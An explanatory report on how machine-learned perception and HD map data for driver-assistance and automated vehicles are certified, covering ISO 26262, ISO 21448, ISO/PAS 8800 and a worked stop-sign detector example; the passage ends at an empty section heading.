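# Certifying machine-learned perception and map data for road vehicles

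## Learned perception, road maps and the meaning of certification

Cars that assist the driver, and even more so cars that drive themselves, depend on a perception component, which is software that turns sensor data into a description of the road, its signs and the objects on it. Much of this software is now machine-learned, meaning that engineers train a statistical model on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Many vehicles also carry a digital road map, which covers what the sensors cannot reach, and mapping companies increasingly use learned models to produce these maps too. Certification is the formal process of vouching that a product meets a rule or is safe enough. Regulators, standards bodies and manufacturers have long certified brakes and lamps, but they have rather little experience certifying a model that recognises stop signs or a database that records where the signs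 are.

### One stop sign, from camera to brake

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, describes how a sign detector fits into an automated vehicle. A camera sends frames to a first stage, which evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes each image. This stage can also reject a frame that is too dark or has dead pixels, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. A detector then draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object, and a classifier labels the contents of each box, for example as "stop sign". The label and position go into an object database, which tracks everything of interest around the vehicle. If the database contains a stop sign on the planned path, decision software commands the brakes.

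The vehicle gets many frames of the same sign as it approaches, so it can miss the sign in one frame and still detect it in another. But the database may still lack a sign, in which case the vehicle may drive into a junction without stopping. It may also contain a sign that does not exist, which makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. A real sign recorded in the wrong place is also dangerous. Hawkins gives the example of a sign meant only for traffic leaving a motorway, which might cause a vehicle staying on the motorway to brake abruptly.

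The map may also include the same stop sign. The robotaxi company Waymo (2020) described how its staff drive sensor-equipped cars down every street of a new area, process the laser scans into a map with speed limits, lane lines and signs, and test the map before sending it to the fleet. With the map, the vehicle can account for a sign that a lorry is hiding. It can also use signs that face other road users. For example, if the map has a stop sign for the crossing road, the vehicle can work out that a car approaching fast from that side should be slowing down but is not.

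Fusion combines camera detections and map data into a single estimate. A stop sign detected by the camera is more credible where the map also has one than in the middle of a block. Other sensors can help identify false detections. Waymo (2021) gave the example of a camera picking up a stop sign that is really a reflection in a shop window, or a picture in an advertisement on the back of a bus, which data from lidar (a laser scanner that measures shape and distance) can reveal. Neither the map nor the camera can always take precedence, because road crews put up signs that no map has yet and cameras report signs that are not there.

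### Behaviour that comes from examples

A programmer could try to write a stop sign detector as explicit rules: look for a red region, count eight sides, check for four white letters. Another engineer could read those rules, compare them with the requirement, and predict what happens when snow covers two of the sides. A learned model instead consists of a very large set of numbers. During training, a program repeatedly runs labelled images through the model, compares the output with the labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The trained model may recognise stop signs extremely well, but it contains no explicit rules that an engineer could read and compare with the requirement.

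Training examples fill much of the role that a specification fills for ordinary software, so gaps in the examples lead to gaps in the model's behaviour. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, describes a training set that lacks one kind of animal. A model trained on it may miss that animal on the road or mistake it for something else, even though its code has no bugs. Such gaps are hard to foresee without driving on real roads. When Waymo mapped Los Angeles, its cars came across hundreds of mannequins outside shops in the Fashion District, which a perception component could mistake for pedestrians about to cross. Waymo uses such finds as training material.

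### Maps for people and maps for machines

A navigation map for a human driver can be somewhat imprecise because, as Axios' *Self-driving cars need a new kind of map* (2018) points out, the driver can tell a sidewalk from a street. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the high-definition (HD) maps that machines use instead, which hold lane boundaries with their type, colour and width, lane centrelines, road markings, traffic signs and the positions of traffic lights. The vehicle matches these features against what its sensors detect to work out its position, often to within centimetres. The map also extends the vehicle's view beyond 200 metres and around corners.

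A kind of map that many cars already use for driver assistance lies between the two. In *How do HD maps extend the vision of autonomous vehicles?*, written for the map maker TomTom, Demuynck (2020) put its accuracy at several metres. That is enough to warn of a speed limit, but not to tell which of two parallel lanes a sign governs. The industry usually cites an accuracy of 10 to 20 centimetres for HD maps, yet Wijaya and colleagues knew of no official international document that sets out what a map must achieve to count as one. An assessor certifying an HD map therefore has to start by asking which errors matter to the vehicle that will use it. The assessor also has to consider accuracy after the day of the survey, because lane paint fades and towns move signs.

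### Who drives, and where

How much harm a wrong sign can do depends on whether a person is still watching the road. The engineering society SAE divides driving automation into six levels, and ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, uses the same scheme in its standard ISO 21448:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the driving | Drives | Does not apply |
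| 1 | Shares the steering and speed control with the driver | Watches the road, responds to it and deals with anything that goes wrong | Limited |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Still watches, responds and deals with problems | Limited |
| 3 | Also watches the road and responds to it | Stays ready to take over on request | Limited |
| 4 | Also copes by itself when something goes wrong | Nothing while the system is active | Limited |
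| 5 | The same as at Level 4 | Nothing while the system is active | Unlimited |

The important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. Up to Level 2, the driver has to notice if the car is not slowing for a stop sign. From Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task while it is active, and engineers call it an automated driving system (ADS). BMW's Personal Pilot, a Level 3 function that became available in Germany in March 2024, lets drivers take their eyes off the road under certain conditions. It uses HERE Technologies' HD map, according to that company's *HERE HD Live Map powers BMW Personal Pilot Level 3*.

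"Limited" in the last column refers to the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. A developer might restrict a function to motorways below a certain speed, in daylight and without snow. The ODD determines what the perception component has to recognise. ISO mentions a driver who switches on a motorway function in a town, where the car fails to react to a stop sign. The standard treats this as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the developer has to consider.

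### Hazard analysis and the ASIL

The car industry's main method for deciding how much care a function needs comes from ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers first list what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle, regardless of how it was built. They then combine each hazard with a driving situation. In an example from the consultancy Kugler Maag, headlights going out is a hazard, and headlights going out at night on a winding country road is a hazardous event.

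Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes the three ratings given to each hazardous event. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure, the likelihood of being in the situation, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control, and refers to control by the driver, not the electronics. A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. If no rating is zero, the table amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals get the label QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough.

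Suppose a car fails to stop at a stop sign and enters a junction with crossing traffic. A side impact can kill, so severity is S3. Where stop signs are common, drivers meet such junctions on a large share of their trips, so E4 seems fair for exposure. An attentive driver can usually still brake, so one might choose C2 for controllability. The sum is 9, which gives ASIL C. In a vehicle without a driver, nobody can step in, so controllability becomes C3 and the same failure calls for ASIL D. These ratings are illustrative. Two competent teams could well differ by a class on one of them, and each class moves the result by a whole level.

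The ASIL does not measure how safe a finished product is. It determines which of the standard's requirements the developer must follow.

### When nothing is broken

The analysis above works when a stop sign goes missing because of a malfunction, such as a loose camera cable or a programming error that deletes an entry from the object database. But a learned detector can also miss the sign while every part of it runs exactly as its developers built it. ISO 26262 does not cover such failures, because the part that contains the hazard analysis excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system performs when it is in working order. A new edition is in preparation, but it was still a working draft in March 2026.

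ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Such a weakness is called a functional insufficiency, and it can be in the specification or in the performance. If the specification omits an uncommon road sign, the system cannot handle that sign properly. If the sensor's range is too short, the car will stop too late even if the specification is perfect. An insufficiency can cause harm only when some circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, exposes it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard.

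ISO names machine learning as an area where such weaknesses matter particularly, and it includes map data in the analysis wherever the data can affect safety. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), later added guidance for learned models. Map data fits ISO 26262 even less well than learned models do. Demuynck reported that carmakers often ask for map data with an ASIL, but in TomTom's view the standard's definitions do not allow one, because map data is always at least a few minutes old. TomTom sells maps, but the mismatch it describes is real, because a map can become wrong when the road changes, even if the map data stays the same.

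The central difficulty is that a car can miss a stop sign even when its camera, model and map have no faults to repair. For example, a town might put up a stop sign after the map survey, behind a tree that later comes into leaf. The camera is clean, but the sign isn't visible in the image, so the model doesn't detect it. The map matches the road as it was on the day of the survey, so it doesn't include the sign either. Fusion detects no conflict between the two sources, and the car drives on. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a chapter of the Model S owner's manual, warns that even the newest map lacks some stop signs and that the car may ignore an intersection hidden from the camera by a tree. It also warns that the car may slow for a sign it has detected wrongly. Tesla therefore requires the driver to watch the road at all times. Systems above Level 2 cannot rely on that constant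 supervision, and a certificate that confirms only that each part matches its specification would not catch the problem.

### Four things called certification

News reports and company announcements use the word "certified" for at least four arrangements, which differ in who takes responsibility and what the holder may do afterwards.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a member state's government approval authority grants type approval by certifying that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant requirements. The authority can designate an outside body, called a technical service, to carry out the tests. Approval allows the manufacturer to put the type on the market. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, confirming that the car matches the approved type, and the authority does not need to inspect each car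 itself.

The United States has no type approval for cars. NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), a handbook from the federal road safety agency, explains that the manufacturer itself certifies that a vehicle complies with all applicable federal safety standards, and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. This certification is enough to sell the vehicle. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards through a testing programme it has run since 1968, and violations can bring civil penalties. Equipment that no federal standard covers needs no certification, but its manufacturer must still notify owners and provide a remedy if it turns out to have a safety defect.

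A private assessor's certificate states that a product, a process or an organisation meets a published standard. It gives no right to sell anything, but a carmaker may demand it from a supplier, and an authority may accept it as evidence. Its value depends on its scope, which headlines tend to blur. Burke, in *Safe Travels*, a post on Nvidia's blog, reported that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had found that version 5.2 of the operating system DRIVE OS meets ISO 26262 at ASIL B. That finding covers the software on which a perception model might run, not the model itself. A certificate from TÜV SÜD for the software firm Validas covers a development process. Mobileye (2026), a maker of driving systems, announced in a headline that TÜV SÜD "certifies" its approach to safety, but the text below described a formal recommendation, after a year-long review, for its safety management system,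 the policies and responsibilities by which the company manages safety. These assessments may be useful to a buyer, but none of them measures how often the perception component misses a stop sign.

A safety case is the developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that a shuttle handles stop signs safely within its ODD, supported by narrower claims about the detector, the map and the brakes, each with its own test results or analyses. The developer writes the case and someone else, preferably independent, reviews it. A regulator can attach a licence to its acceptance of the case, but a consultant cannot. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), a study for the British transport ministry, recommended this route for low-speed automated vehicles, arguing that the technology changes too quickly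 for prescriptive rules and that no standard method of assurance exists yet. The United Nations' 2026 rules for automated driving systems also call for a safety case.

That flexibility makes assessment harder. Prescriptive rules specify what to measure and what counts as failure, whereas the reviewer of a safety case has to judge whether someone else's argument is complete, and needs enough access to the developer's data to find what it leaves out. The case also becomes outdated as the software and the roads change. Sustainable Truck & Van's *TÜV SÜD to certificate Einride's autonomous safety management governance framework* describes a review that includes examining how Einride, a driverless truck developer, maintains its "living safety case" and evaluates changes to its technology.

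## Where the software rules of ISO 26262 do not fit a learned model

ISO 26262 assumes that software built with enough rigour will contain few enough mistakes, and it does not ask developers to measure how often their software fails. The ASIL sets how much rigour is enough. Part 6, which covers software, begins with general topics and then moves through safety requirements, architecture, the design and coding of units (the smallest pieces of software that engineers can test alone), unit verification, integration, and tests of the finished software (ISO, 2018). Engineers draw this sequence as a V, in which each step up the right side checks the result of a step down the left.

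The sequence assumes that a person writes code from a description. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, point out that IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, even advises against using artificial intelligence. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through every requirement in the 2011 edition of Part 6. They concluded that the conflict arises because nobody can completely specify what a perception component should do or read a trained neural network to see what it does.

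### What counts as a pedestrian

The standard expects safety requirements complete enough for engineers to check every later step against them. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which a programmer can meet with lidar, radar and ordinary signal processing because an obstacle has a physical definition. They compare it with "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", which is harder to specify because pedestrians have no such simple definition. A standing figure with two arms, two legs, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but so is someone in a wheelchair, or someone whose head is behind a parked van. People seem to learn such categories partly from examples, which is also why developers use machine learning for them.

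Even a stop sign is hard to specify for a detector that receives pixels. Traffic rules fix the sign's shape, colour and lettering, but no rule lists all the arrangements of pixels that show a red octagon at dusk, at an angle and half covered in snow. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. A formula can define a pedestrian as connected legs, arms, torso and head, but "leg" and "head" are just as hard to define.

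A training set cannot replace a specification. A specification applies to every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a training set is finite and may contain few of the dangerous cases because they are rare. Training also does not verify the model, because it adjusts the model to agree with those same examples.

The missing specification also breaks traceability. The standard requires each hazard to be traceable through a safety goal and a requirement to the code, so that an assessor can see which code guards against which hazard. In a programmed detector, a requirement to accept partly hidden signs can be traced to particular lines of code, but in a network it can be traced only to the network as a whole, because the same weights (the numbers set in training) handle hidden signs, faded signs and everything else. Retraining makes this worse. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki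 (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, note that even with an unchanged training set, retraining can produce a very different internal structure, so an assessor can reuse little of the previous assessment.

### Architecture and unit design

At the architecture step, the standard calls for a hierarchy of small components with distinct tasks. A vehicle with a separate detector, tracker and planner meets this requirement even if one of them is a network, but an end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into steering commands, does not. It may develop something like components during training, but they can change arbitrarily when the developer retrains it. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside individual components. The architecture step also calls for mechanisms that catch errors, such as plausibility checks and redundant channels.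 Developers can put these around a network too, although a plausibility check requires some definition of what is plausible.

For unit design the standard lists ten principles, among them initialising variables, limiting the use of pointers and giving each variable a unique name. The code that runs a trained network consists mostly of repeated multiplications and additions. It could follow all ten principles, but that would reveal nothing about the weights, which determine what the network recognises. Salay and Czarnecki found no generally accepted equivalent principles for models. They proposed that developers choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and justify anything more opaque in the safety case. For camera images this may not restrict developers much, since more capable models are usually harder to interpret.

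### Code review and coverage

Unit verification relies heavily on people reading each other's code. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) points out that a large network can have hundreds of millions of weights. A reviewer who read them all would learn very little. Software can explain single decisions, for example with a heat map of the pixels that influenced the result. Salay and Czarnecki warn against explanations written by a second model that learns how a person might justify the answer. Such an explanation can be convincing without reflecting how the network reached its result, so it cannot support a safety claim.

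The standard also calls for measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised, called structural coverage. Statement coverage is the share of lines that ran, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occurred. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome of its decision by itself. These measures are useful in ordinary software because an untested line may contain a mistake or add a function that nobody asked for. A typical image network, however, runs almost the same lines for every image. One photograph of an empty car park could bring statement coverage close to 100%, and a thousand photographs of snow-covered stop signs would then add almost nothing.

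Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of the network's computing elements that at least one test activates. Salay and Czarnecki thought that metrics of this kind could serve the intent of the original rule. The two experts interviewed for *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) were less interested in coverage than in how sharply the output changes when the input changes slightly. Their doubts about coverage seem justified, because tests can activate every neuron once and still try few of the possible combinations. If 1,000 neurons are each either on or off, there are up to 2^1000 combinations.

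Unit tests raise another problem. Developers can fix every software error they know about, so the standard treats each failed test as serious at every ASIL. Yet developers may be quite satisfied with a network that misclassifies 1% of its test images, even though each misclassification is a failed test. The standard does accept a very low failure rate for hardware, since nobody can eliminate random faults. Engineers at Borg and colleagues' Swedish workshops asked whether misclassifications could count as hardware failures, with the same numerical targets. The analogy is weak because electronic parts fail at random times, mostly one car at a time. A fixed network will normally repeat its mistake whenever it gets the same image, so every car in a fleet might miss the same stop sign.

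### Integration, final tests and tools

Integration causes the least trouble, because engineers can test a network's interfaces, memory use and timing much as they would for other software. Salay and Czarnecki proposed no changes to the last two steps of Part 6. The earlier gap still affects the final tests, however. They compare the software with its safety requirements, so passing them shows only that it meets the requirements people were able to write down. Test conditions also matter more than for ordinary code, because a model may perform worse if the vehicle's camera sits at a different angle from the one that collected the training images. Participants in the Swedish workshops, who included car and truck makers, discussed how far a truck developer could reuse images taken from the height of a car.

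ISO 26262 also requires tool qualification, which means showing that developers can trust a tool whose faults could put an error into the product or hide one. For ordinary code this concerns compilers and test tools, but for a learned model it extends to the labelling software, the training framework and the scripts that split the data into training and test sets. A bug in one of these may only make the model slightly worse at recognising certain signs, without crashing anything. Salay and Czarnecki wanted developers to verify such tools against documented requirements and, ideally, to qualify them. The workshop participants complained that existing toolchains suited human-readable code and that companies were filling the gaps with immature tools of their own.

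### How many of the techniques still apply

In their 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 and examined the 34 that apply to units. They sorted these into three groups:

- Some work unchanged, mostly because they treat the software as a black box. Testing with values at the edge of the permitted range is one of these. Fault injection also works, since a tester can break connections in a network or change its weights at random.
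- Others need adapting. A walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together, is impossible with a network in its usual form.
- About 40% do not apply at all, like the rule about variable names.

Many of the techniques the standard highly recommends fell into the first group, but mainly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

Salay and Czarnecki used a finer score in their 2018 report. For each ASIL, they gave a method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if the standard highly recommends it. The score is the total weight of the usable methods divided by the total weight of all methods, averaged over the four ASILs.

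| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but nobody can interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A network that detects pedestrians has both problems at once, and they did not score that combination. The percentages also measure how much of the standard still applies, not how much safety is preserved. Radlak and colleagues objected that the 2017 analysis did not examine how well the remaining techniques catch faults peculiar to machine learning, so a technique counted as usable could still be poor at catching them.

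### The Swedish workshops and interviews

Henriksson and colleagues started from the same 34 unit techniques. The standard highly recommends 27 of them for ASIL D, and according to the Waterloo analysis, seven of those needed adapting, including inspection, static code analysis and branch coverage. The two experts they interviewed, both in automotive functional safety, agreed on three changes. Requirements should apply to the training process and the design of the network, because the finished weights are hard to understand. Assessors should look at sensitivity to small disturbances. Testing needs more carefully designed cases, as well as methods that detect when a model is uncertain or receives inputs outside its training data. These are suggestions more than findings, because they come from only two people.

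Borg and colleagues drew on a wider group, holding six workshops involving companies such as Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo, then running a survey in the summer of 2017. The workshops, which used a camera that detects animals as their example, did not settle whether a network is a software unit or a larger component, how much coverage is enough, or which accuracy figures belong in the requirements. Of the 49 practitioners who answered the survey, 29 said their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features based on machine learning, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. Respondents came from the researchers' own network and LinkedIn groups, and fewer than half worked mainly in the car industry, so the figures are a rough guide at best. Borg and colleagues concluded that closing the gap required new standards instead of gradual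 updates to ISO 26262.

### The case for keeping the standard

Radlak and colleagues, most of them at the safety consultancy exida, took the opposite view. ISO 26262 still governs the safety-related hardware that a network runs on and the conventional safety-related software it exchanges data with. They also argued that the standard leaves much room for interpretation. For example, it calls for fault injection tests without defining them in detail, so developers could define equivalents for networks. They assigned each machine learning activity, starting at the concept phase, to one of the documents that ISO 26262 already requires. Their worked example, a lane detector, shows where the evidence could go, but they left the pass and fail criteria for that evidence out of scope.

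The specification gap is also only partial. Salay and Czarnecki proposed that developers write the strongest partial specification they can, made up of constraints that every pair of input and output must satisfy. For example, the constraint that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall allows a check to reject taller detections. Another constraint, called an invariant, requires the classifier to give the same answer when an image is changed in certain ways, such as by shifting it one pixel or adding snow. Context can also supply constraints. For example, a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin, like those Waymo's cars encountered in Los Angeles.

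Such constraints are useful, but they omit the most important requirement, which is when the detector must report a pedestrian. A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" would satisfy both the height limit and the invariant. Adding the missing requirement would rule out this detector, but it raises the grounding problem again.

Salay and Czarnecki also suggested that, before using machine learning, developers check whether ordinary programming could meet the safety requirement instead, perhaps in a stricter form. For example, a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, and a programmer can specify what counts as an obstacle. This approach helps with collisions but hardly with stop signs, because a vehicle that halted at every roadside object would be useless.

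### What later standards took up

All of these studies predate the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 and the 2024 publication of ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, which Salay and colleagues had wanted ISO 26262 to recognise. But Salay and Czarnecki observed that the draft of ISO 21448 applied at the vehicle level and had no counterpart to the software requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262.

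ISO/PAS 8800 falls between the two camps because it is a new document that tailors or extends the two existing standards. It includes counterparts to several of the earlier proposals: safety requirements for supervised machine learning, a life cycle for data sets with their own requirements and verification, and a clause on confidence in training frameworks and tools. Its annexes cover the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning and how to identify software units within a network, which was one of the workshops' open questions. The recommendation to keep machine learning inside components seems to have had less influence, because the specification is not restricted to particular AI methods. ISO also judged that it could not set detailed requirements for the process or the product, given the range of uses and the pace of change, so each project has to build its own safety argument.

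### Learned components without a safety level

The mismatch with Part 6 matters less to a developer whose perception component is rated QM instead of being assigned an ASIL. This rating is common for driver assistance up to Level 2, where the hazard analysis can count on an attentive driver. A developer may also reach QM by assigning the ASIL to an independent monitor. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that people in the industry wrongly assume that a QM component cannot cause a SOTIF hazard.

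Their example, from the chip maker Qualcomm, is an advanced Level 2 function (often called Level 2+) that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component checks whether the car is on a suitable road. In the scenario, the car is outside the ODD, on a road that is close to a motorway and looks like one. The system wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers the function, and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

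| Analysis | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | S2 | E2 | C2 | QM |
| ISO 21448 | S2 | Not rated | C2 | Developer must assess the remaining risk |

The ISO 26262 ratings add up to 6, one short of ASIL A. The SOTIF analysis requires a closer look whenever severity and controllability are above zero, even if exposure is low. Abbaspour and colleagues identified a flaw in what the model had learned as a possible cause. They then assumed that the remaining risk was too high and derived a requirement that the vehicle use diverse sensing methods to confirm that it is inside its ODD.

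The example is hypothetical, and its ratings are debatable. Someone with no hands on the wheel may find a sudden swerve difficult to control, which would justify C3 and therefore ASIL A. If so, the example may show a lenient rating more than a limit of the standard. The general argument does not depend on the example, because ISO 26262 assigns QM to an event rated S1 and C1 even at the highest exposure, and the ASIL concerns only malfunctions.

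The QM label can also affect whether a team applies ISO/PAS 8800, because ISO ties the specification's use to whether developers can foreseeably allocate safety requirements to the AI component. A hazard analysis that ends in QM gives the component no such requirements, so a team that stopped there might never apply the specification. In the motorway example, the perception component gets its safety requirement from the SOTIF analysis, which brings it within the scope of ISO/PAS 8800.

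## The ISO/PAS 8800 procedure, followed for a stop-sign detector

ISO/PAS 8800 starts from the safety requirements for the AI system, which engineers derive by analysing the vehicle's hazards under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The AI system is the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. The developer then works through the phases of the AI safety lifecycle. Each phase produces documents or test results, called work products, which serve as evidence in an assurance argument for the AI system. This argument forms part of the vehicle's safety case.

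Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, went through the lifecycle once for a stop sign detector intended for British roads. The example covers only errors that arise because the model is not good enough, and leaves hardware faults and ordinary programming errors to ISO 26262. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional pre-processing software stays under ISO 26262. The stage of Hawkins's detector that evens out light levels and rejects dark frames would therefore fall under ISO 26262.

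| Phase | Input | Main work products | Claim in the safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Vehicle-level safety analysis, description of the vehicle and its ODD | Definition of the input space, safety requirements, known insufficiencies | The requirements are sufficient for safety |
| Design | Safety requirements | Architecture, requirements in machine learning terms | The new requirements preserve the meaning of the original ones |
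| Data | Machine learning requirements | Data requirements, data sets, safety analysis of the data | The data is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete |
| Training | Development data and internal test data | Trained model, development log | The chosen model meets its requirements in internal tests |
| Verification | Chosen model, independent data | Verification report | The model also meets them on data its developers did not prepare |
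| Validation | AI system installed in the vehicle | Validation report | The installed system meets the original safety requirements |

Hawkins stopped after verifying the model by itself, so the example has no validation in a vehicle.

### Missed, false and misplaced signs

The developer first defines the input space, which is everything the AI system may receive. One part of the definition describes the roads, weather and light in the ODD, and the other describes the data, such as the size and resolution of the images. The team adds detail to both parts as it learns which features of the environment affect the output.

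The safety requirements come from a chain of estimates. The team decides how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then divides by the number of stop signs the vehicle will meet over that distance. The result is the acceptable probability of missing one sign. The frame rate and the decision software determine how many frames need a correct detection, while the vehicle's speed and brakes determine how early the detections must come. Hawkins arrived at three requirements for the detector:

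- It must correctly detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must not report one in more than about 1% of frames.
- It must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins did not publish the numbers behind this chain, but simple mechanics gives a rough idea of the speeds that 80 metres allows. A car that slows by 3 metres per second every second, a fairly gentle stop, can halt within 80 metres from about 79 km/h (49 mph) if it starts braking at once. From 60 mph, the limit on many British country roads, it would have to slow by 4.5 metres per second every second, which is uncomfortable on a dry road and impossible on ice. The 80-metre figure therefore suits slower roads, and the ODD should reflect that.

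The false-detection requirement in the BSI document is ambiguous. Where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that the detector must correctly report nothing in more than 99% of such frames. But it could also mean that only a false-detection rate above 99% is forbidden, so a detector that reported nonexistent signs in 98% of those frames would pass. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, word the same example more clearly, requiring the probability of a false detection to be less than 1% in each frame. An assessor should insist on this wording.

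Even 1% is a lot, because a detector that analyses ten frames per second could report a false sign every ten seconds on average. The vehicle can tolerate this only if the decision software waits for detections in several consecutive frames. If it waits for three and the errors are independent, a false alarm occurs about once in 28 hours. However, an advertisement with a picture of a stop sign might cause a false detection in every frame, and waiting would not help.

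### What "95% of frames" allows

The same problem affects missed signs. Suppose a car gets 20 frames of each stop sign before it has to brake, and a test drive passes 100 signs. The detector then receives 2,000 frames containing a sign and meets the requirement if it misses no more than 100 of them. It matters a great deal how those 100 are distributed:

| | Errors scattered over frames | Errors concentrated on certain signs |
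|---|---|---|
| Missed frames | 100 of 2,000 | 100 of 2,000 |
| Distribution | One frame of every sign | All 20 frames of five signs |
| Frames with a correct detection | 95% | 95% |
| Signs missed altogether | None | 5 of 100, or one in twenty |

Random errors would produce something close to the scattered case. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the detector would miss more than half of a sign's 20 frames only about once in two billion signs. Suppose the decision software needs a detection in at least half the frames, and the vehicle meets 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles. The vehicle would overlook one sign in roughly nine billion miles. With the concentrated-error detector, which also scores 95%, it would overlook ten signs every 1,000 miles.

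Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between, but independence is a poor assumption. A faded sign is faded in every frame, and low sun can dazzle a camera for several seconds. Successive frames also look similar, so a network that misses a sign in one will often miss it in the next.

Paterson and colleagues' version of the requirement refers to "any stop sign", which could mean 95% for each sign individually. That would rule out the concentrated case, but a single sign behind a hedge could then violate the requirement. It would be more useful to limit the share of signs that the vehicle fails to detect in time, and to investigate each of those signs. The next section covers how many signs a test needs to support such a limit.

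### From metres to mean average precision

The training team needs requirements it can measure on labelled images. Hawkins combined the three safety requirements into a single requirement that the mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs be at least 0.90.

To calculate this score, test software compares each reported bounding box with the reference box that a person drew. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives the intersection over union (IoU). A detection counts as correct if its IoU exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5. The software then calculates precision, the share of reported signs that are correct, and recall, the share of real signs that the detector found. If the detector also reports detections with lower confidence scores, recall rises but precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.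 The mAP is the mean of average precision over several classes or IoU limits.

A further requirement concerns robustness. The mAP must stay at or above 0.90 over the following conditions, which Hawkins describes as a simplified list:

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
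| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

A detector with an mAP of 0.90 can still fail the safety requirements. In a simplified example, one detector finds the sign in 90% of frames and never raises a false alarm. Another finds it in every frame, but one in ten of its reports is false at every confidence level. Both have an average precision of 0.90, but the first fails the 95% requirement. The score also averages over many confidence levels, while the vehicle normally uses a fixed one.

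The share of test frames that contain a stop sign also affects how many of the detector's reports are correct. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 95% of the frames that contain one and reports a false sign in 1% of the others. If half of the test frames contain a stop sign, 99% of its reports are correct. If only one frame in a hundred does, as might happen in ordinary driving, fewer than half of its reports are correct. This is one reason to agree with Hawkins that verification data should not be balanced the way training data is.

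IoU is least suited to checking the position requirement. A stop sign is about 75 centimetres wide, so a sideways error of 1.2 metres moves the reported box off the sign and the IoU drops to zero. The same error along the road barely changes the box. A sign 41.2 metres away looks only 3% smaller than one 40 metres away, so the IoU is still about 0.94. If the vehicle estimates distance from the size of the box, a detection with an IoU of 0.5 could place a sign 40 metres away about 12 metres too near or 17 metres too far.

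Hawkins recognised that the developer has to justify the link between the mAP target and the 1.2-metre limit. The proposed check is to show that an IoU low enough to miss the target also breaks the limit. This is the wrong way round, because the developer needs to show that a detector that meets the target also places signs within 1.2 metres. Passing the check would establish only that the target is no stricter than necessary.

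Paterson and colleagues write that a single value can rarely serve as a threshold for safe performance. It would be safer to use mAP for comparing candidate models, and to set separate limits for missed signs, false alarms per hour and position error in metres.

### Five requirements for the data

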